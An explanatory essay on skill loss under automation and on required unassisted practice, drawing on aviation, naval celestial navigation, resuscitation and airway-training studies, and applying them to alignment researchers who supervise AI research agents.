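# Required practice without automation as a remedy for skill loss, in other professions and in AI alignment research

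## What unassisted practice is and why professions require it

Unassisted practice means doing a task, at set times, without the automation or AI that normally does or assists with it. Airline pilots switch off the autopilot and fly an approach by hand. Surgeons who mostly operate through keyhole incisions also train in open surgery. Pupils who use calculators all year sit a mathematics exam without them. On an ordinary day the machine does the task at least as well as the person, so the practice can look like wasted time.

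Professions require unassisted practice because of skill decay, the loss of a trained skill through lack of use. A person who hands a task to a machine stops practising it but is usually still responsible for the result, and the machine may one day stop working or give a wrong answer.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote the classic account of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about process control, the running of plants such as chemical works and power stations, but also drew on aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to eliminate the operator. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These are to check that the automatic system works correctly and, when it does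 not, to call someone more experienced or take over.

Taking over from an automated process requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly and quickly with very few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects, and makes the output oscillate around the target. Bainbridge wrote that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the judgement of how much to adjust and when. An expert who has spent years watching an automated process may therefore have become a novice again. Such an operator has to wait for the instruments to respond to each action, and then cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own correction. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual even though lack of practice has reduced it.

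Working without automation also requires knowledge, which decays much as skill does. People recall knowledge faster when they use it often, and an operator learns how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing what happens. People retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises.

Operators also need to know the current state of the process, which no practice rule can provide. Those who ran plants by hand built up this knowledge, and some came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get it. A person who must suddenly take over from a machine lacks it, however well they have kept up their skills.

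Bainbridge thought watching the machine was in some ways harder, though it looks easier. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source where almost nothing happens. Requiring a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, but someone has to notice when an alarm fails. A deeper difficulty made Bainbridge call the task impossible. Owners install the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge, at a more general level, whether its decisions seem acceptable.

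As a remedy for the loss of skill, she suggested letting the operator control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. "If this suggestion is laughable", she wrote, the employer must provide practice on a simulator. A very primitive simulator can teach the basic behavior of a process, but people can learn fast, accurate reactions only on one that closely reproduces the real process. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so emergency training has to teach general problem-solving strategies more than set responses. She added that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators seldom have to step in, while an operator who deals with alarms all day gets plenty of practice on the job.

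Bainbridge based her argument on earlier laboratory and industrial research on skill and did not report a trial of the hands-on period. But a later review, *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years*, credits her short paper with a profound influence on thinking about automation.

### Deskilling and never-skilling, fallback and verification

Deskilling is skill decay that happens because a machine has taken over the task. This sense is now common in medicine, where *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* defines deskilling as the erosion of a capability that a clinician already holds. An example is a radiologist who read scans alone for twenty years, then with software for five, and now misses things she would once have caught. Bainbridge used the word differently, for a job reduced to monitoring and the loss of status that this brings.

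Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the task during training. For example, a medical student may never learn to form a diagnosis if software proposes one before he has tried. *AI In Dental Education* likewise distinguishes experienced clinicians who lose a competence from trainees who do not develop it. Bainbridge recognized both dangers in 1983. She noted a concern that former manual operators were relying on their old skills to supervise automated plants, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

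An occasional session without the software might be enough to refresh the radiologist's skill. The student never learned the skill, so he can't maintain it with an hour of practice a month. According to JMIR, a publisher of digital health journals, Liu and colleagues propose that never-skilled learners like him also do not know when to trust an AI system's output and when to check it by other means.

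That last point concerns verification skill, the ability to tell whether the machine's output is right. This differs from fallback skill, the ability to do the task oneself when the machine fails or is unavailable, as when a ship loses its satellite signal and the navigator works out its position from the stars. A navigator uses verification skill when the satellite receiver is working but they look at the position on the screen and say "that doesn't look right". The phrase comes from Walter O'Donnell, who supervises the US Navy's course for ship navigators, in the Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*. He believes that students who learn manual methods before electronic ones come to understand what the electronics are doing, and so notice when the electronics go wrong.

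O'Donnell, an instructor, makes the important assumption that practising a task by hand also maintains the ability to check a machine that does it. This is plausible where the person and the machine work in roughly the same way. It is less plausible in the case that worried Bainbridge, where the computer handles more than any person could follow. An operator there might keep excellent manual skills and still be unable to tell the computer's good decisions from its bad ones.

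### The five parts of a practice rule

"Practise without the machine" is too vague to follow or to evaluate. Any working rule has to settle five things.

- The skill. Someone must choose which ability to protect, and whether they want it for fallback or for verification. Flying a smooth approach is one skill, and diagnosing why the autopilot disconnected is another.
- The dose, meaning how much practice and how often. It depends on how fast the skill fades over the retention interval, the time between the last practice and the next use or test. Some professions fix the dose by a recency requirement, under which a person must have done the task within a stated period to be allowed to do it professionally. Others use recurrent training, which qualified people repeat at fixed intervals.
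- The setting: real work, a simulator, or a classroom exercise. What matters is transfer, the degree to which practice in one setting improves performance in another.
- The test, which shows whether the person can still do the task. Hours of practice do not establish that.
- The enforcement. An authority may only advise, as the US Federal Aviation Administration largely does on hand-flying. It may issue a requirement. Or it may set an examination, so that candidates practise because they will otherwise fail.

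Bainbridge's proposal covers which skill to practice, how much to practice it, and where. She did not say how a plant manager would check whether the hands-on period had worked, or what would make operators do it on a busy night.

### The Navy goes back to the stars

The US Navy's experience with celestial navigation includes all five parts. Navigators use a hand-held instrument called a sextant to measure the angle between the horizon and the sun, a star or a planet, then calculate the ship's position from several such sightings. This was an everyday skill until the satellites of the Global Positioning System (GPS) provided far more accurate positions with no effort.

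The Navy stopped testing celestial navigation before it stopped teaching it. James Fox, a master chief quartermaster (a senior enlisted navigation specialist), told Naval Today, in *USS Bonhomme Richard sailors navigate by the stars*, that in the mid-1990s the Navy stopped inspecting ships for the skill and dropped it from the examinations for his trade. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015), the officers' academy at Annapolis cut its course in 1998 and the fleet ended all training in 2006. The Navy's own account, Arneson's *Charting a New Course* (2015), dates the academy's decision to 2006 instead. The Navy cut the training because young officers had to learn a complex electronic charting system, and Rear Admiral Michael White, then head of Navy training, told Michigan Public, in *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The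 Stars For Officers* (2016), that training time was limited.

The Navy resumed celestial navigation training for ship navigators in 2011 and at Annapolis in 2015. Officers gave two reasons, which match the two kinds of skill. The first was the need for a fallback, because an enemy could jam, hack or destroy the satellite system and, as an academy official told the Los Angeles Times, "there's no backup". White's argument was closer to verification. He compared officers who lacked the fundamentals to drivers who blindly follow their car's navigation system and end up somewhere they never meant to go.

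Arneson describes only three hours of celestial navigation at Annapolis, taught with homework and tests as part of a broader navigation course. Arneson also describes a formal entry in the manual of officers' core competencies, meant to make the teaching permanent. Ocean Navigator, a magazine for sailors, objected that this was a survey that left out the core work of a celestial navigator. Arneson's Navy account quotes a commander who says that officers with this skill can always get safely from one point to another. Three hours of principles cannot support that claim, and officers would have to become competent through practice on ships.

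One example of unassisted practice is the February 2022 voyage of the assault ship USS Essex from Hawaii to California, during which the bridge crew had no electronic navigation. O'Donnell and Chlaupek (2025), who ran the voyage, describe it in *Ships must practice celestial navigation*. The ship covered more than 1,800 nautical miles in five days (six, according to the U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home*). The crew had rehearsed on two earlier ocean crossings, plotting by the stars while GPS was available and comparing the results. During the voyage, staff in a room away from the bridge kept a satellite display and had orders to warn the navigator if the ship strayed more than 10 nautical miles from its track. The display thus protected against serious mistakes and provided a way to check the crew's accuracy. The ship drifted 5 miles off track on the first day and stayed within 2 miles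 after that. The work was demanding, since O'Donnell and Chlaupek both had to be on or near the bridge for about 18 hours a day, and the hand calculation took three or four hours daily.

Since 2015 the Navy's navigation manual has required every ship to complete a day's work in celestial navigation daily, but few ships do. O'Donnell asked more than 1,000 of his students whether they had ever done one, and fewer than half said they had. Most admitted that celestial navigation was the first part of the job they dropped when they were busy with administrative duties. His tally is informal and may be too high or too low, but it comes from the people responsible for the exercise. O'Donnell and Chlaupek recommend that navigators hand in the previous day's checklist with the ship's noon report, so that the captain can see at once when nobody has done the work. The Department of War reports that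 the commander of the surface fleet has more recently ordered all ships to practise celestial navigation on open-ocean crossings, but it gives no figures on how many comply.

### Why the question has reached alignment researchers

Alignment researchers work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. A researcher forms a hypothesis about how a model behaves, designs an experiment that could disprove it, writes the code that trains or probes the model, and decides whether the result means what it appears to mean. AI research agents, which plan, code and run experiments over many steps with little human input, now do much of that work.

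The concern about skill loss extends to science generally. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* argues that researchers who rely on AI to design experiments, analyse data and draw conclusions risk losing their ability to evaluate research critically, replicate it and scrutinise its methods. The studies it cites find that generative AI use correlates with weaker critical thinking, but they do not establish which causes which.

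A researcher who supervises an agent has the two jobs that Bainbridge described, but their relative importance differs from a pilot's. Most experiments, unlike an aircraft in flight, can wait while someone relearns how to run them. Bainbridge thought that where shutting a process down is simple and cheap, the straightforward course is to automate the shutdown. By that reasoning, fallback skill is less urgent in a laboratory than in a cockpit. Verification skill matters more, because a badly designed experiment can run without error and produce a clean graph without setting off any alarm. In alignment research, that graph may be the evidence on which a company decides that a model is safe to release, and the agent that produced it may share the faults the experiment was meant to find.

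It is also uncertain whether enough people will be able to check such work. Today's senior researchers learned to build experiments by hand, just as the first supervisors of automated plants had learned to run plants by hand. Someone entering the field now can publish without learning to do this. Pilots have a regulator and pupils have an examination board, but no authority licenses alignment researchers or could withhold a qualification from one who had stopped practising. Any rule requiring practice would have to come from the laboratories that employ them or from the researchers themselves.

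## Which skills fade when a machine takes over

Research on forgetting has found that, among the skills a practice rule might protect, hand-eye skills last fairly well without practice, while the thinking that goes with them fades sooner.

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer drew this distinction in 1971, when regulators were worried about pilots who did not fly at all. They trained two groups to fly a simulator by instruments, as pilots must in cloud, giving one group twice as much training as the other. After four months without flying, both groups could still control the aircraft. Some of their scores for tracking, the continuous work of holding an aircraft to its assigned path, had dropped, but never by enough to matter in operation. They had forgotten more of the procedures, the set sequences of separate steps, and that loss was large enough to matter.

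*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) collects the usual explanations for why people retain continuous tasks better than step-by-step procedures. In a continuous task, a person repeats the same small actions and so keeps practising well past competence. A pilot holding an altitude may make hundreds of corrections in a flight, but sets the final approach course once. Continuous tasks may also form a more coherent whole in memory than a list of steps. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since a forgotten step counts as an error while a slightly clumsy correction hardly affects the score.

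The people in the 1971 study had stopped flying, whereas airline pilots today fly constantly but let computers do most of the work. They can still switch the automation off occasionally, and they are supposed to monitor it. Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA's Ames Research Center, and three co-workers studied whether that is enough to maintain their skills.

### Sixteen pilots in a 747 simulator

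Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, recruited 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, seven captains and nine first officers. They had an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, 623 of them in the past year. Each spent about five hours in a full simulator, flying into Memphis, an airport most of them had never used. A working 747 pilot sat in the other seat and did whatever the pilot asked, but had instructions not to point out problems or suggest solutions.

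The first test measured hand-eye skill at three levels of automation. With full automation, the autopilot steered, the autothrottle set the engine power, and the aircraft followed a route stored in the flight management computer. At the middle level, the pilot moved the controls by hand but followed the flight director, a display that shows which control movement to make next. At the lowest level, the pilot flew from the basic instruments without autopilot or flight director, which pilots call raw-data flying. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or went so far off course that the course needle hit the end of its scale.

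The pilots mostly flew well by hand. During the arrival they missed 4 of 48 assigned speeds with full automation, 11 of 48 with the flight director and 7 of 48 on raw data, but the differences were not statistically significant. On the approach they made no errors with the flight director and only a few without it. The exception was the missed approach, a busy few minutes in which the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. There they missed 2 of 32 assigned speeds with the flight director and 12 of 32 without it. All 16 pilots remembered doing plenty of raw-data flying in their early training, but only two still practised it even sometimes. Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' hand-flying skills were rusty but largely intact.

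Navigation went much worse. The researchers took away the flight management computer and asked the pilots to find their way with VOR beacons, the radio stations that airliners used before computers held the route. Every pilot had trained on VORs and none still practised with them. They remembered how to work the equipment, and all but one tuned the beacon correctly and all but one flew to it. The trouble came in keeping track of the flight:

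- Four pilots failed to start a descent to an altitude that they had just read off the chart and said aloud.
- Four did not set the final approach course printed on the chart.
- Seven misplaced the missed approach point, where a pilot who cannot see the runway must give up the landing.
- Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach.
- Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning it.

Only one pilot flew the arrival, approach and missed approach without any of these errors. On an ordinary flight, the computer and its moving map do nearly all of this work.

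In the last test the researchers secretly switched off the system that warns crews about faulty instruments and then introduced three faults. The pilot's altimeter lagged, the pilot's heading indicator pointed the wrong way, and a blocked sensor system gave false airspeeds on every display in the cockpit. Out of 16 pilots, these numbers reached each stage:

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | What happened |
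|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lag | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude by more than 300 feet |
| Skewed heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| False airspeed everywhere | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was odd, but they often failed to find the cause before the aircraft went somewhere it should not. All five pilots who did not look at another altimeter failed to hold their altitude, but so did seven of the eleven who did look, so checking was not enough. When the airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 followed it until they set off the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column when the wing is close to losing lift. At the first warning, 14 pilots correctly lowered the nose, but only five added power. Half the pilots sorted the problem out after no more than two warnings,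 and the rest had between 4 and 13.

### Wandering minds, and the limits of a small study

About every two minutes, except in the fault tests, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the immediate task, the flight more generally, or something else. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time with full automation and 7% of the time in raw-data flying. This drifting made no measurable difference to how well they held speed, altitude and course, but pilots whose thoughts drifted more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect match). Those whose thoughts drifted more across the whole session also set off the stall warning more often (0.76).

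Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had got out of the habit of following the flight while the computer flew it, and that their skills declined for lack of this mental practice. Automation is meant to free pilots to think ahead, and if Casner and colleagues are right, pilots keep their skills only if they use the spare time that way.

The data fit that explanation but don't establish it. The sample was only sixteen people, so by the standard calculation the observed correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The researchers also measured wandering thoughts and errors on the same day, which leaves it unclear whether a history of inattention caused the errors. A tired pilot would score badly on both without any such history, and a pilot who never navigated well might also be prone to wandering thoughts.

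Also, nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, and the study included no comparison group who still navigated by beacon. The evidence that they once had the skill is their own recollection of their training. The tests also differed in difficulty. Following a stored route by hand is a familiar exercise, but many pilots fresh from training might fail to sort out a total loss of airspeed information with the warnings disabled and a silent colleague in the next seat. This difference in difficulty may explain some of the gap between the two kinds of skill.

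The reassuring half of the result is also uncertain. The difference between 4 and 11 missed speeds out of 48 was not significant, but a study this small would miss a moderate difference. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills* describes a study with worse results for hand-flying, in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. They performed all five below the US standard for an airline transport pilot certificate, although they believed that they had kept a high degree of skill.

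The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they use different standards. Casner and colleagues counted only errors big enough to matter in operation, so a pilot could be 250 feet off altitude without being marked down, whereas certification requires more precision. A pilot can easily lose some precision and still be able to land safely, which is roughly what "rusty" means. In navigation and diagnosis, many of the 16 pilots fell short even on the more lenient measure.

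### What the wider research on forgetting adds

That study was small and covered only one type of aircraft. For broader evidence, Arthur and colleagues' meta-analysis of skill decay pooled 178 independent results covering 8,719 people, after discarding 11 outliers. For each result, they divided the change in performance between the end of training and a later test by the spread of scores among the people tested. A loss of 1 on this scale is large, enough to take someone who was exactly average at the end of training down to about the 16th percentile of the same group.

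| Time without practice | Number of results | Average loss, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | none |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | 1.27 |

The paper's table shows a large loss of skill within a week of the last practice, and the loss then moves up and down as the gap grows. The abstract describes a loss that goes from almost nothing to 1.4 after more than a year, which is how people often remember the study. Nobody regains a skill by leaving it alone for two months, so the smaller loss at 29 to 90 days must reflect different tasks in different studies. Half of the results come from gaps of a week or less, and only three come from gaps of more than a year. The table supports the claim that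 unused skills decay, but it is little help in estimating how fast.

Cognitive tasks, which involve problem solving and decisions, lost 1.15 on average, and physical tasks lost 0.75. Tasks scored on accuracy lost 1.00, against 0.32 for tasks scored on speed. If that pattern holds at work, someone who returns to a task after a long break may work at nearly their old pace but make more mistakes, which an observer judging by fluency could miss. However, people can trade speed against accuracy, so the two scores are hard to interpret separately.

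One finding seems to contradict the 1971 study. Arthur and colleagues expected continuous tasks to last better than fixed sequences of steps, but found a loss of 1.04 for continuous tasks and 0.71 for fixed sequences. They attribute this to cognitive tasks, which fade faster and made up 85 of the results for continuous tasks but only 24 of those for fixed sequences. They had too little data to separate the effect of a task being cognitive from the effect of it being continuous. Whether a task is physical or cognitive is therefore a safer guide to what will fade than whether it is continuous or step by step.

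Arthur and colleagues had reason to think cognitive skills might last better, because people can rehearse them in their heads. They cite earlier work in which mental practice helped retention more for cognitive tasks than for physical ones. But they excluded studies in which people rehearsed during the gap, to measure the effect of no practice at all. The idea that mental rehearsal preserves cognitive skills fits Casner's account of the 747 pilots quite well. A pilot can keep up navigation skills while the computer flies by working out each next step along with it, and loses them by thinking about something else. Hand-flying is harder to rehearse this way, but it also needs less rehearsal.

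Later and larger work on motor skills also found that they hold up well at first. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, covered only skills that involve moving something, and left out tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which Arthur and colleagues had included. Using only studies from before 1999 and following the older method, Tatel found a loss of 0.13 within the first week for tasks scored on accuracy, compared with 1.01 in the older analysis. Most of the early loss in the older analysis therefore probably came from tasks with little or no movement.

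Motor skills do fade eventually. With the newer studies added, accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations for each month of disuse, and speed by about 0.06. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimates that people lose half of what they gained from training after about six and a half months for accuracy and 13 months for speed. Extra training at the start may not protect these skills indefinitely. A review by MITRE (2021), a US non-profit research organisation, describes an experiment in which 465 students practised a tracking task for either one hour or eight. The students who practised longer became better at it, but after two years without practice the two groups performed alike.

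Almost all of this evidence comes from conditions unlike professional work. Laboratory studies supplied 88% of the results in the 1998 analysis. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis limited to workplace-relevant training, found a much smaller average loss, 0.38, and no clear straight-line relation between the loss and the length of disuse. In that analysis, according to Tatel, tasks with high cognitive and low physical demands lost 0.35, while tasks of the opposite kind showed a slight gain. Effect sizes vary a great deal between analyses, but every analysis that compared cognitive and physical skills found that cognitive skills fade more.

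### Losses that stay hidden

Office work requires very little hand-eye skill, but people who do it can still lose abilities without anything going visibly wrong. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) studied accountants who had relied for about a decade on a system that automated part of their routine work. When the firm stopped using the system, the accountants found they had lost skills they had once used every day. Until then the work had been coming out correctly, so neither they nor their managers had much reason to suspect a problem. This is a single case, with no test of the accountants' ability before the system arrived, and it cannot show how common such losses are.

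Pilots who have lost some skill at the controls will probably notice it on their next hand-flown approach, because the aircraft wobbles. They get no such signal as their ability to work out where the aircraft is fades, because the map display shows its position before they need to work it out. People also judge their own remaining skills poorly, as the 30 pilots who overrated their own flying did. A profession that relies on its members to report that their judgement is slipping will therefore learn of the problem late.

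When nobody specifies what to practise, people tend to practise the visible part of a skill. Of Casner's 16 pilots, 11 at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on "to keep my skills sharp". The computer still works out what to do, and the pilot carries it out by hand. Casner and colleagues thought this was probably too little even to maintain instrument scanning, and it gives no practice in navigation. Seven of the pilots said their airlines' recurrent training sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but those seven handled the faults no better than the others, perhaps because the drills covered only a few familiar failures.

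US rules for pilots are consistent with thinking skills fading faster. A private pilot can go almost two years without flying and still take off alone in clear weather, but after six months without practice may no longer fly by instruments. These rules limit only time away from flying, so they do not affect a pilot who flies 623 hours a year while a computer does the navigating. The US Navy's daily celestial navigation exercise is an exception to the general pattern, since it consists mostly of working things out.

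Casner and colleagues propose that pilots either practice the cognitive skills more often, in flight or on a simulator, or pay closer attention to what the automation is doing. The second remedy lets pilots leave the automation on, but standard procedure already told them to check the computer's descent point with a rough calculation of their own and to compare a new course with the chart, and these pilots still struggled. Casner and colleagues also doubted whether people can be made much better at watching a system that seldom fails, as Bainbridge had thirty years earlier. Scheduled practice is the safer choice, provided it includes deciding what to do and working out what has gone wrong.

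This matters more for alignment researchers than for pilots, because designing an experiment and interpreting its result are almost entirely cognitive skills. The reassuring finding about manual flying skills does not apply to them. A laboratory could ask its researchers to write code by hand every Friday and still let an AI agent choose the hypothesis, the controls and the analysis, much as a pilot can turn off the autopilot and still follow the flight director.

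## How often practice has to recur

Practising the right skill does little good if the sessions are too far apart. The right interval depends on how fast the skill fades, how much loss the profession can accept, and whether people would have time to relearn it.

### The decay curve

The usual picture of skill loss is a curve that drops steeply at first and then flattens. The simplest formula with that shape assumes that people lose the same fraction of what they have left in each equal period:

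R = 0.5^(t/h)

Here R is the share of the gain from training that remains, t is the number of months without practice, and h is the half-life, the time it takes to lose half the gain. *Procedural skill retention and decay* estimates that h is about 6.5 months for the accuracy of motor skills.

If a hospital wants its staff to keep at least 80% of what they gained from training, they need a refresher about every two months (0.5^(t/6.5) = 0.8 gives t = 2.1), assuming that each one restores the full gain. Raising the floor to 90% shortens the interval to one month, and lowering it to 50% lengthens the interval to six and a half months. The interval therefore depends as much on the chosen standard as on the rate of forgetting.

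It is not settled whether skills fade along this curve. Tatel fitted a straight line to largely the same data. Curved lines fitted the speed scores no better. They fitted the accuracy scores better, but Tatel rejected them because they implied that people eventually start to improve with further disuse. However, Tatel's straight line for accuracy starts with a loss of 0.25 standard deviations at zero months. A quick early drop would produce this result, because a straight line cannot follow it.

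The table compares the curve with a straight line that also reaches 50% at 6.5 months.

| Months without practice | Gain remaining, curve | Gain remaining, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 92% |
| 3 | 73% | 77% |
| 6 | 53% | 54% |
| 12 | 28% | 8% |

The interval between practice sessions matters little when choosing between monthly and quarterly practice, but it matters a great deal for a profession that retrains people once a year.

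The half-life is an average over very different tasks. In Tatel's data, accuracy fell by about 0.16 standard deviations a month on laboratory tasks and 0.05 on real-world ones, and people who had occasional chances to perform during the gap kept more of their skill. Working professionals may therefore lose motor skills more slowly than the worked example suggests.

### Thirty-eight beginners in Delft

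Wijlens, Zaal and Pool (2020), in *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks*, trained 38 complete beginners because researchers can't ask working pilots to stop flying for six months. Nearly all were students at Delft University of Technology. Each used a sidestick in a simulator to match a constantly changing target in pitch (nose up or down) and roll (wings tilting). The simulated aircraft was about the size of a Boeing 757 and was hard to control because it was flying close to a stall. Everyone did 100 runs of 90 seconds over four days.

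The researchers then split the students into three groups of similar ability. One group came back only after six months, another after three and six months, and the third after two, four and six months. The early retests had only five runs, to limit relearning, and the six-month test had 25.

At the end of training, the average error was about 1.3 degrees in pitch and 1.8 in roll. By each group's first retest it had risen by an average of 0.19 degrees in pitch and 0.58 in roll, but it was still far below the 3.5 to 7 degrees with which the groups had begun. The groups' first retests, which came after two, three or six months, did not differ significantly, so Wijlens and colleagues concluded that most of the loss happens early, after which it slows. They had expected little loss at first and then accelerating loss, because two earlier flying experiments had found that pattern.

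With 12 or 13 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between two months and six. Wijlens and colleagues want a new study with groups at least twice as large and gaps ranging from a few hours to several years.

In the formula used to measure relearning, each run closes a fixed fraction of the gap between a person's current error and the best level they will reach. For the group that stayed away for six months, the fraction in pitch was 0.065 during first training and 0.226 at the retest, so closing half the gap took about ten runs the first time and about three the second. In roll the improvement was smaller, from about 15 runs to 10. The group with a short test at three months also relearned much faster than it had first learned, in both pitch and roll. The group with two earlier retests had lost so little by six months that the formula gave no sensible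 estimate.

The evidence on refreshers is mixed. After a two-month gap, five runs brought people back to a level that the researchers could not distinguish from their level at the end of training, but after three months five runs were not enough. Wijlens and colleagues take this to hint that short, frequent refreshers work better than long, rare ones. But at six months the students who had practised at three months did worst, and those who had not practised at all did about as well as those who had practised twice. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the experiment does not show which interval is best.

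### Refresher trials in resuscitation

Hospitals have better evidence on how much practice is needed, because cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) is easy to score and thousands of staff must know it. CPR keeps blood and oxygen moving in a person whose heart has stopped, by pressing on the chest and blowing air into the lungs.

Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills*, randomly assigned people to practise every month, every three months, every six months or once a year, and analysed results for 167 of them. In each session, participants did two-minute rounds of CPR on a manikin, with on-screen feedback and a coach correcting them, until they reached an "excellent" standard or had tried three times. To meet that standard, at least 90% of compressions had to go 50 to 60 millimetres deep at 100 to 120 a minute, with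 the chest rising fully after each one. After a year, 58% of the monthly group met it, compared with 15% to 26% in the other groups.

The monthly group also practised more in total, so the trial can't separate the effect of frequency from the effect of amount. This may not matter to a hospital, since each session involved at most six minutes of CPR. Even with monthly practice, 42% of people did not meet the standard.

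In *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2020) assigned 475 American nursing students to the same amount of practice, four sessions, spaced a day, a week, a month or three months apart. Of these, 396 finished. Although all the students held a current life-support certificate, before the first session they averaged only 55 to 62 out of 100 on compressions and 16 to 23 on ventilations (the breaths). The pass mark was 75. The table shows the scores from just before the fourth session alongside the results of Anderson's trial.

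| Time between sessions | Reached "excellent" CPR after a year (Anderson's trial) | Average compression score before fourth session (Oermann's trial) | Average ventilation score before fourth session (Oermann's trial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | not tested | 90 | 88 |
| 1 week | not tested | 88 | 85 |
| 1 month | 58% | 83 | 78 |
| 3 months | 26% | 81 | 68 |
| 6 months | 21% | not tested | not tested |
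| 12 months | 15% | not tested | not tested |

Oermann and colleagues conclude that beginners may benefit from practising on consecutive days or weeks. This is reasonable advice for learning CPR, but the scores are weak evidence of how well students retain it. The daily group took its last test one day after practising and the quarterly group three months after, so the study doesn't show what the daily group would have remembered after three months. The quarterly figures are more useful to a hospital. After three sessions and another three months without practice, the average student could still pass on compressions but not on ventilations.

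The American Heart Association's Resuscitation Quality Improvement programme follows this pattern. Staff do short sessions at work every quarter instead of a course every couple of years, which the association says verifies their competence and maintains it for longer. Oermann's students trained on the programme's mobile station, which has a manikin and a screen that shows the depth and rate of each compression. A session includes 60 compressions and 12 ventilations with this feedback.

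Quarterly practice looks like a compromise between skill and cost. In Anderson's trial it left about three-quarters of people below the excellent standard, though the programme's own pass mark is easier to reach. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of CPR retraining for children's emergencies, found no agreed interval. Studies with monthly or more frequent sessions generally reported better skills, while results were mixed for less frequent sessions. As little as two minutes of practice a month could improve skills on a manikin, but no direct link to patient outcomes was shown. According to the review, frequent sessions also cost more, and people drop out of them.

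### A rare procedure retained for a year

Boet and colleagues (2011) found that anaesthetists kept a far rarer skill after a single lesson. They tested 38 senior anaesthetists on emergency cricothyroidotomy, an opening made through the front of the neck into the airway. It is the last resort when a patient cannot breathe and neither a mask nor a breathing tube helps. Each anaesthetist treated a simulated patient in this state, had a debriefing and a lesson, and tried the case again. Half came back after six months and half after a year, with no further teaching. Experts scored videos of the attempts without knowing which attempt they were watching. Both groups still did better than before the lesson, and the one-year group did about as well as the six-month group.

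This conflicts with the CPR trials less than it seems to. Boet and colleagues showed that people still performed better than before they were taught, while Anderson and colleagues tested whether participants met a strict fixed standard. The anaesthetists were also specialists who manage airways for a living, and they faced the same case each time.

A later trial with a pass mark is less reassuring. Nielsen, Lundorff and colleagues (2024), in *Anesthesiologists' skills in emergency cricothyroidotomy mandate a brush-up training after 3 months*, tested 54 specialists in Denmark, 37% of whom had trained in the procedure within the past year. Half got a brush-up on a simulator before the tests, and 93% of them passed both, compared with 15% of the others. The brushed-up group averaged 52 seconds, compared with 77 for the others. Three months later, 75% of the brushed-up group still passed, and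 they were as fast as before. The fall from 93% to 75% narrowly missed statistical significance, so the data support regular brush-ups more strongly than any particular interval, including the three months in the title.

### Overlearning and spaced practice

Training can also make a skill last longer, so that refreshers are needed less often. One method is overlearning, which means continuing to practise after first getting the task right. Smith, a physician who reviews medical research, describes a course in which anaesthetists repeated the neck procedure until they did it flawlessly and then did it twice more. Reaching the flawless attempt took about four minutes and typically three tries, so the extra practice took little time.

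The Delft experiment fits the idea. The students' pitch control levelled off earlier in training than their roll control, so they had many more practice runs in pitch after that point. Their error later rose by about 15% in pitch and 33% in roll. But pitch may have been easier, since roll errors were harder to see on the display. Overlearning also has limits. In MITRE's example, the extra hours of training made no difference after two years.

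Spaced practice splits a given amount of practice into sessions with gaps between them. Donovan and Radosevich (1999) combined 63 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Distribution of Practice Effect* and found that people who spaced their practice performed 0.46 standard deviations better than people who crammed. The average person who spaced their practice therefore did better than about two-thirds of those who crammed, though the benefit varied with the type of task.

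Instructors may miss the benefit, because performance during a course is a poor guide to what trainees retain. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) warns that trainees can do well by rote or by picking up cues found only in the training. Instructors who never see them afterwards cannot tell whether they kept the skill.

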